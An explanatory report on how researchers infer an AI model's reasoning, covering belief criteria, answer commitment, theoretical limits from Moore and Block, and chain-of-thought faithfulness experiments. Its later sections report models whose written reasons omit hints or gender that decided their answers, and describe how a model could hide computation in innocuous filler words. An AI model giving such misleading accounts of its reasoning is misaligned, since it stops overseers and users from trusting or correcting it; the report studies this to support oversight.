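# Reverse engineering an AI model's reasoning: what can show how it reached a belief, and whether that justifies the belief

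## Beliefs, processes and explanations in a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. They answer questions and can give reasons for their answers. Reverse engineering a model's reasoning means using its behaviour, internal state and training to work out how it reached an answer. The subject draws on machine learning, whose researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals, and on epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief.

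Suppose an engineer gives a model the drawings and calculations for a steel footbridge and asks whether the design is safe. The model answers that it is and gives three reasons: the girders can carry twice the expected load, the deck's natural frequency is well above the frequency of footsteps, and the foundations rest on rock.

This answer raises four questions. What computation turned the drawings into the word "safe"? The model might have compared the loads with the strength of the girders, or responded to a title page that looks like those of approved designs. What in its training made it likely to answer this way? Perhaps nearly all the engineering reports in its training text ended in approval, because rejected designs are seldom published. Do the three reasons describe either the computation or the training? And is the conclusion justified, whichever theory of justification one holds?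 The girders may be strong enough even if the model never compared their strength with the loads, and if it did, it may have misread a drawing.

This report uses two terms to distinguish these questions. The *process* is the series of causal steps that produced a particular answer, not the training that shaped the model. *Stated reasons* are whatever the model writes to work out or explain its answer, before or after giving it.

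### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the list at each position (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). These lists, one for each layer and position, are the model's activations. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

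A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, and it yields one token. Software picks that token from among the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence, however hard the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single pass therefore cannot perform an open-ended search, in which the number of steps depends on what the search finds along the way. Many current models get around this limit by writing a *chain of thought*, a stretch of working text, before their final answer. Each token in it becomes input to the next pass, so the text can store partial results. The paper cites an idealised proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that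 a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps on an input of length n, if it may write t(n) tokens.

A language model carries information from one pass to the next through the words it writes and through attention, which makes activations at earlier positions available to later ones. But information moves only from earlier layers to later layers, so a result that appears in the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. A chain of thought can therefore help the model reach an answer and still omit part of what produced it.

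A model's weights determine what each layer does to the numbers. These are billions of adjustable values that normally stay fixed once training ends. Developers set them in two phases. In pretraining, they give the model the opening of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can produce fluent text. In the second phase, the model writes several answers, people or another model rate them, and developers adjust the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For models that write long chains of thought, developers also reward correct final answers to problems that a computer can mark. In the bridge case, pretraining could have taught the model how engineers argue, and the reward phase could have taught it to give the firm verdicts and tidy reasons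 that users like. Neither phase ordinarily checks whether the reasons a model gives match the computation that produced its answer.

### What would count as a belief

*Belief* here means a stable disposition to affirm a proposition and rely on it across rewordings and tasks, and doesn't imply consciousness. The model believes that the bridge is safe only if it also answers "no" when the engineer asks whether the bridge is dangerous, and relies on that judgment in other tasks, for example by leaving the bridge off a list of designs that need more work. A single answer of "safe" is weak evidence of such a disposition.

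This definition concerns what a model does, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would have to be true inside it. They look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark when producing text. They look inside for a practical reason. Economists can elicit a person's beliefs by offering bets, but this doesn't work on a model, which cannot collect winnings. Researchers can, however, read all of a model's activations. They usually look for such a representation with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions on what a probe finds, each a matter of degree.

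*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. A probe can easily meet this requirement by accident. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored well on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of guessing.

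*Coherence* requires the readings to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. A method that reads the model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", in either order. Properties other than truth can also pass this test, so a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe might look quite coherent.

*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading a representation to work across subjects. A representation that worked for the relative size of numbers but not for the locations of cities would not qualify. The evidence on uniformity is somewhat discouraging, because Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

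*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it writes. Suppose a prompt describes a rainy day and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation they altered. This condition matters most in the footbridge case, because a probe might show that the model represents "the girders are strong enough" as true even though it based its verdict on the title page.

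### Whether models have beliefs at all

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets their conditions. They reject the common argument that none could because a language model only predicts the next token. In their view, this confuses what training rewarded with how the model earns the reward. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) adds an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in the model's activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across many phrasings, several languages and pictures. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model steered unrelated conversations to the bridge. Counting words would not obviously produce a single pattern that responds to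 the bridge in so many forms and also changes what the model writes.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They are confident that language models have the representations. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. Probes recovered the state of the squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when the researchers edited the activations to change the represented state of a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

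Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about action, where they call the evidence inconclusive. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, can point to coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. Representationalists require internal states that play the right causal role, and may be able to settle the matter by looking inside the model. Both have to explain why a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case its varying answers would be signs of insincerity. Neither reply would reassure the engineer. If each conversation creates a new agent,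 asking again tomorrow would tell her about a different one, and if the model aims to please, it may say "safe" because it thinks she wants to hear that.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same behaviour without attributing literal beliefs to the model. On their account, a chatbot continues the conversation as a fitting character would, and it is "role-play all the way down". In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that has agreed to think of an object does not settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, a different object may appear that fits the answers equally well. On this view, when the chatbot gives its footbridge verdict it is playing a competent engineer, who would give reasons. The twenty questions example applies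 less directly to models that write a chain of thought. Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, and a chain of thought can serve as one.

Shanahan has since explained that his objection is to how the word "belief" is used. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he rejects the reading on which models are just next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He argues that the word originally applies to creatures that find things out and adjust what they say and do. A person who wants to know whether a pot is full can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats this capacity to check words against the world as central to belief in its fullest sense. The word fits better as developers give models images, tools and bodies. This position is much closer to Goldstein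 and Levinstein's than the talk of role-play suggests. Whichever side is right, researchers can test whether a model has a disposition to affirm that the bridge is safe that stays stable across rewordings and tasks.

### Answer commitment

Some experiments use "belief" for a much narrower state, the answer a model would give if stopped partway through its reasoning. *Answer commitment* is a better name for it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measure it by making the model answer immediately, first with no reasoning and then after each sentence of its chain of thought. The answer is fixed once it stops changing for the rest of the chain. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Single measurements are noisy. On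 multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back about three times per chain, so Datta and colleagues also smoothed the series of answers to keep only the changes that lasted.

How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers and probes with a second model that read only the chain of thought. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers revealed the final choice well before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, the text kept pace with the model's internal state almost exactly in DeepSeek-R1 and less closely in GPT-OSS, another large model.

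Commitment is not enough for belief, because a model could be committed to "safe" by its third sentence and still answer "unsafe" when the question is reworded. Early commitment also does not prove that the later reasons are false, since a valid proof may end with a long restatement. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable from whether the visible steps caused its internal computation. It dates commitment from the point at which the model would give the *correct* answer, so this measure cannot be used for a bridge that nobody has checked yet. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead tracks the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, right or wrong, and looks for the point at which they settle before any answer appears in the text.

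### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) distinguishes two virtues of an explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer, an account the paper takes from Jacovi and Goldberg. It is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the footbridge file contains a note reading "approved by the chief engineer", and deleting only that note changes the model's answer from "safe" to "unsafe". The model's three reasons, about girders, frequency and foundations, are plausible but unfaithful. They may all be true, and an engineer might well have given them herself, but they leave out the note, which the answer depended on. Now suppose the model had written that it answered "safe" because of the note. This explanation is implausible, because nobody would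 accept it as an engineering argument, but it is faithful. It is also more useful to the engineer, because she then knows to redo the calculation.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that current training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Human text contains many patterns of good argument, and training on people's ratings teaches a model to imitate the way people reason. Faithfulness is harder to train or test for, because no one has a set of true explanations to compare with the model's. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful can do harm outside engineering too. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, relies on race or gender, and justifies its recommendations on other grounds.

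People want to know the process so they can predict what a model will do in cases nobody has tried, find the errors behind its wrong answers, and decide whether to accept conclusions they cannot check themselves.

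## What inputs and outputs can establish in principle

The engineer with the footbridge drawings sees only what she sends the model and what it writes back. She can vary her question as often as she likes, for example by weakening the girders or by changing or removing the title page. Mathematicians, psychologists and philosophers studied what such tests can reveal long before chatbots existed, and most of their results describe the tests' limits.

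### Two ways to reach 5050

Suppose two computer programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One starts at zero and adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to n. The other computes n(n+1)/2. Both print 5050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n. They are *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning that they give the same output for every input. No list of inputs and outputs, however long, can show which program produced it.

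Running time can help distinguish the loop from the formula. For n = 1 billion, the loop makes a billion additions, while the formula still takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. A programmer could hide this difference by adding a delay to the formula program that grows in proportion to n. But the loop cannot finish sooner than its additions allow, so a quick answer for a huge n rules out the loop, unless the program had already stored the answer.

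Errors can also reveal which method a program uses. Many programs store whole numbers in a format with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The formula program multiplies before it halves, so from n = 46,341 its product exceeds that maximum, and it typically returns a negative number. The loop stays correct up to n = 65,535, so the programs are not behaviourally equivalent between those two values. Equivalence therefore depends on whether an observer counts only the answers that ideal arithmetic would give, or also the running times and failures of a real computer.

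Timing reveals less about a language model. Every forward pass goes through the same layers, so a hard token takes about as long as an easy one. The closest equivalent to running time is the length of the chain of thought. Datta and colleagues found that a model may keep writing long after its answer has settled, so this length can mislead in the same way as the added delay.

### Moore's sealed machines

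Even an observer who has seen every possible output cannot tell behaviourally equivalent processes apart, and real observers see only some of the outputs. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, and the state determines its output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but cannot open the machine. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further test.

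The rival machine only has to copy the original for as long as the experiment lasts and then do something else. For example, a program could print the correct sum for every n except 8,314,159, and a million tests on other numbers would not reveal the error.

But the rival needs extra states to keep track of when to change its behaviour. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states, she can rule out rivals that need more. Moore showed that a finite experiment can then identify the machine, up to the names of its states, if two further conditions hold. The machine must be able to get from any state to any other, because otherwise a single wrong key might put some states permanently out of reach. And no two states can behave alike in every test, because no experiment could reveal the duplicate.

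The experiment may also take far too long. Like a combination lock, a machine can do something unusual only after the right sequence of key presses. With ten keys and a code 20 presses long, the experimenter might have to try 10^20 sequences. A chatbot runs on a finite computer, so it also has a finite number of states, but far too many for such an experiment to be practical. Prior knowledge about a language model, such as a limit on its size, can rule out rival explanations that tests alone leave open.

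### Anderson and the debate over mental images

Psychologists met a related problem in the 1970s, when they argued over whether mental images resemble pictures or descriptions. Experiments on mental rotation were often cited as evidence for pictures. People judged whether two drawings showed the same object, and the time they took rose steadily with the angle between the objects, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

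Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle how the mind stores images. A theory of how an image is stored predicts nothing until it also describes the process that uses the image. A theorist can therefore change the form of storage and keep the same predictions by changing the process to match.

In Anderson's construction, theory A has pictures and an operation that rotates them, and theory B has exactly one description for each picture. To rotate an object, B translates its description into the picture, applies A's operation and translates the result back, so it always gives the same output as A. B could also reproduce the response times without any picture, by storing the angle as a number and increasing it in small steps.

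Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured descriptions, argued that patterns of timing and error can rule out some theories. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that if two programs behave alike, evidence for one over the other has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output. Pylyshyn held that the main evidence of this kind is "relative complexity evidence", which is about how much more work the system must do for one input than for another.

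Evidence of this kind makes theory B harder to defend. Anyone who holds it has to explain why the translation takes no noticeable time, or why a stored number would rise in small steps when it could jump straight to its final value. They can add whatever assumptions they need, just as the programmer could add a delay, but each new result may require another assumption. As in physics, we have more reason to believe a theory that predicts all the results from one assumption, even though nobody can prove that no other theory would fit them.

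Pylyshyn also pointed out that timing can mislead. People know that a real object takes longer to turn through a larger angle, so they may reproduce that delay when a psychologist asks them to imagine turning one. The times would then reflect what people know about turning, not the form in which they store images. A chain of thought could mislead in the same way. Human solutions show where people slow down and check their work, so a model trained on them might produce a long passage of checking by imitation.

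### Block's lookup machine

Anderson's rivals do comparable work, but Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that does almost none. Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This view refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

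Programmers first list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

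Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but the skill is his opponents'. Block would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as humans do but had quite different psychological mechanisms. For his argument, he has to show only that one kind of process does not qualify as intelligent.

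Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. He starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, including those that nobody can build. Some researchers in artificial intelligence would add that an intelligent system must avoid such explosive growth in its search. Block answers that this requirement is a condition on the internal process, so it supports his view that intelligence depends on that process.

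*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example no longer shows that intelligence depends on more than behaviour. It does still show that different processes can produce the same behaviour, because a lookup and a calculation can return the same sentence whether or not either counts as intelligent.

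The objection about size matters more for real models than for Block's argument about definitions. No model can store 10^1500 conversations, so one that answers well across a wide enough range of new questions cannot be only a lookup table. As with Moore's machines, a limit on size rules out a process that the outputs alone can't. But this reasoning applies to the model's performance as a whole and doesn't show how it produced any single answer. Block describes a hybrid that combines a fairly small stock of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. A model could likewise work out most of its answers and still repeat a memorised verdict on one famous bridge.

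Block's machine also shows that a belief, defined as a disposition, implies little about its source. With suitable entries in its list, the machine could affirm that the footbridge is safe however the question was worded, and rely on this in any typed task. By that definition it would believe that the bridge is safe, although it had never compared a load with a girder's strength.

### Recovering a network from its answers

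An observer who knows that a system is a neural network of a certain kind can rule out a lookup table, and can sometimes also work out the network's weights from its outputs. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the weights can be recovered this way for many networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. It passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

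A network with one input x and one unit might compute 3 × ReLU(2x − 4). Its graph is flat at zero until x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An observer can find the bend and measure the slope by trying different values of x. But she cannot tell this network from one that computes 6 × ReLU(x − 2), because the two have the same graph.

In a larger network, each unit has a boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches on or off. First-layer boundaries are flat and extend across the whole input space, while those in later layers bend where they cross the boundaries of earlier layers. Rolnick and Körding search along random lines for points where the slope of the output changes, fit a flat surface around each point and test whether that surface continues far away. The surfaces that continue belong to the first layer, and their equations give its weights. The bends in the other boundaries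 then give the weights of the next layer, and the procedure repeats.

The method recovers a network only up to its symmetries. Nobody can recover the original order of the units in a layer, because shuffling them along with their connections changes no output. The scale of a unit's incoming weights can't be recovered either, because an opposite change in its outgoing weights cancels any change in that scale, as in the example with 3 and 6. Some networks have further ambiguities. If one unit is off whenever another is on, a slight change to the weight between them never affects the output, so no query can determine that weight exactly.

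Rolnick and Körding tested the method on small networks, some of them trained to recognise handwritten digits. They very accurately recovered the first layer in networks of two to four layers, and the second layer in two-layer networks, though they sometimes missed a small fraction of second-layer weights. They concede that a designer can defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scale and complex architectures among the method's limitations and notes that it needs many queries. A chatbot is much harder to reverse engineer because it has billions of weights and uses attention, and its users usually see only words that software picked partly by chance.

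Even a perfect recovery of the model would not explain an answer. Anyone can download the roughly four billion weights of Qwen3-4B and compute the exact probability it assigns to each possible next token. They still would not know whether the model had compared the loads with the girders or responded to the title page. Similarly, someone could copy the formula program instruction by instruction without noticing that it adds whole numbers.

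An explanation has to identify which input features and intermediate results led to the model's output, and it should hold in similar cases. Researchers who have the weights can look for one by altering a copy of the model and observing what changes, although several explanations may fit the same network.

### When the written steps must do some of the work

Many processes could produce the same output, but for some problems, a model's limits can help rule out some of them. If a model could not have solved a problem in one pass but solved it after writing out its work, it probably did part of the computation in the writing.

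A ball is under one of five cups, and a model must work out where it ends up after a long list of swaps. The model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so that each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine the whole list within a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, study how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how much it writes before answering. Besides the simulation of Turing machines described earlier, they give limits for several lengths of text, using standard classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a polynomial number of gates that can check whether most of their inputs are 1. NC¹ allows the depth to grow in proportion to the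 logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Following the ball through lists of every length, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need memory of about log n | Deciding whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets, if L and NL differ |
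| About n | Every problem like the cups, where a machine with finitely many states reads the input once | Anything that needs memory growing faster than n |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Anything outside P |

NL, in the second row, is the class of problems that a machine with the same small memory could solve if it could also guess correctly at each step. The argument that writing is necessary depends on two standard but unproved conjectures, that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ and that L differs from NL.

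The results also depend on an idealised transformer. The upper limits assume that its numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. To show what a transformer can compute by writing out intermediate steps, Merrill and Sabharwal further assume that attention divides evenly among the positions it selects, and they slightly change how the transformer masks and normalises its inputs. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Feng and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that transformers can solve one problem in modular arithmetic with a chain of thought and probably cannot solve it without one.

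How strong the argument is for a real model depends on the problem. The theorems cover inputs of unlimited length, but the engineer's file has a fixed length. A network can also shorten the cup problem by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. About 1,000 swaps then take ten rounds, and a million take 20. A model with several dozen layers might be able to do this in a single pass.

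The argument is more convincing for problems such as applying a set of if-then rules until nothing new follows. Each conclusion may depend on the one before, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works in general. Theory alone can't show whether a particular model needed its chain of thought for a particular question, so researchers have to test it.

### Why necessary words may still mislead

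A model may need to write tokens before its answer even when those tokens mean nothing. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that transformers can learn to use filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to solve some problems that they fail to solve when they must answer immediately. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results through attention. This computation happens in the activations, so a reader can't see it in the text.

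Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't let a result from the last layer return to the first. A row of identical dots also contains no information about where the ball is. If a problem requires more sequential steps than the layers allow, at least some of the tokens have to vary with the intermediate results.

Those tokens need not be readable. A model could write "well", "so", "now", "then" and "next" to stand for the five cups, and read them back to track the ball. A reader would take them for padding. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs would also apply to this model, because they depend on how many tokens the model writes, not on what they mean in English. As in Anderson's construction, the representation changes, the process that reads it is adjusted to match, and the answers stay the same. Training on human text probably makes ordinary wording more likely, but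 the seriality argument does not depend on it.

Written working that is readable and necessary may also explain only part of an answer. Suppose the footbridge model adds up a long column of loads in its chain of thought because it cannot do so in one pass. The engineer then has good reason to think the written subtotals produced the total. But the model may not need a long computation to write "safe". It could get that word from the title page in a single pass, without using the correct sum written just above it.

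## Experiments on the reasons a model writes down

The engineer cannot tell from a single answer whether "safe" came from the title page or from the load calculation. She could remove the title page and, if the verdict changes, check whether the model's reasons had mentioned it. This would show whether the written reasons leave out something that affected the answer. To test whether the answer depends on those reasons, she could leave the file alone, change part of the chain of thought, such as a subtotal, and let the model continue from there. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment on thousands of exam questions, changing either the question or the model's reasons.

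### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the first design in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or a suggestion attributed to an authority (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). The features influenced models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

Later studies turned this into a rate. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. The hint changes 40 answers, and the model's explanation mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, so the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because nothing suggests that the hint affected them.

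Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two models that write long chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. The questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Young reports disclosure rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint. Chen and colleagues also tested training that rewarded models for answers they could get from hints. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

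Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA without a hint, and then with each of six hints that favoured the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. Five of the hints were written into the prompt, and they flipped 10,276 answers in total. The sixth, which moved the favoured option to first place, flipped only 186 answers and added no text for the model to mention, so Young left it out of the comparison.

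The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 69.7% across all the flipped answers. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which each have 32 billion weights, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

| What the hint claims | Flipped answers | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, by keyword search and a panel of models |
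|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's data mark this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

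The two columns of rates describe the same 10,276 chains of thought. For one column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. For the other, the researchers searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as disclosure, and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three models. If a chain mentions the professor but then presents its answer as reached independently, the keyword search would count it as disclosure, but Sonnet might not. This may be why the professor hint has the second-lowest rate in Sonnet's column and the highest in the other.

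The results also depend on how the researcher words the hints. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of hints in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader standard for disclosure, and the model may have changed between the studies. A disclosure rate depends on the hints and the counting method as well as the model, so it makes little sense to compare rates across studies.

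Models also mention the hint more often in the chain of thought than in the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, Young found a mention in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what is in the chain. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

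Someone deciding whether to use a model may care more about how often a hint changes its answer without the model mentioning it. This depends on both how easily hints sway the model and how often it discloses them. Hints changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's. Qwen disclosed the hint in 68.3% of those cases and Seed in 39.7%, so for both models, roughly 14% of hinted answers changed without disclosure.

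All of these rates are accurate only if the hint caused every flip, but some answers would probably change after any rewording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower a model's performance. If 5 of the 40 flips in the example would have happened anyway, and none of those 5 explanations mentions the hint, the true rate is 10 out of 35, or 29%. A control run with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would help estimate how many flips the hint didn't cause.

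### Omission and falsehood

A low disclosure rate does not show that the model wrote anything false, because an explanation can leave out the hint and still contain only true statements. Likewise, an engineer who explains a choice without listing everything that crossed her mind isn't lying.

But an omission can mislead when the missing factor decided the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

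The reasons changed along with the preference. In one sample explanation, the younger woman was better qualified because of her problem-solving skills. In another, written after the swap, the older woman had the advantage because of her age and experience. Both reasons are sensible for a nurse, and neither misstates a fact about the candidates. Together they suggest that the model's preference depended on gender and that the explanations used whichever qualifications fitted it, but a reader who saw only one explanation could not notice this.

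Boppana and colleagues connect such omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as is needed and no more. Developers train reasoning models mainly to reach correct answers. Relevant and accurate working helps with that, but the reward does not depend on whether the text is concise or reveals early which answer the model will give. This would explain why chains of thought tend to stay on topic and avoid obvious falsehoods, yet run long and leave things out. Boppana and colleagues admit that this explanation is less helpful for Turpin and colleagues' finding that models justify answers with reasons that did not produce them.

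The nursing example comes from a general method for comparing what affects a model's answers with what its explanations mention. The method compares concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders, because explanations usually refer to concepts rather than individual words. For each question, a second model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. Matton and colleagues then calculate two scores for each concept.

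The first score is the concept's causal effect, which measures how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For the gender swap, the probabilities of A and B went from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so the divergence is

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

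This would be zero if the swap had made no difference. The second score is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. For gender it is zero, and for age it is 67%, the average of 62% before the swap and 72% after. The model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two scores across all the concepts. It is high if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

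Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ambiguous questions designed to bring out social bias. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, gave the most faithful explanations. All three models' explanations left out the influence of safety measures, which earlier tests on the same questions had not looked for. On medical questions, the explanations were also misleading about which evidence had affected the models' answers.

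Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that mentioned every concept a tenth as often as it should could still get a perfect score. The method also covers only the concepts that the second model lists. For the footbridge file, that model might list the design loads and the foundation type but miss the layout of the title page.

### Artificial hints and ordinary questions

Users rarely include hints like "a Stanford professor favours option C" in their questions, so rates measured with planted hints may be a poor guide to ordinary use. *From Plausible to Actionable* goes further and argues that existing tests of faithfulness, many of which alter the input and compare the outputs, are unsuitable for explanations models give of themselves.

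A model may also acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Testing only one kind of hint would have given a misleading picture of how open the model was.

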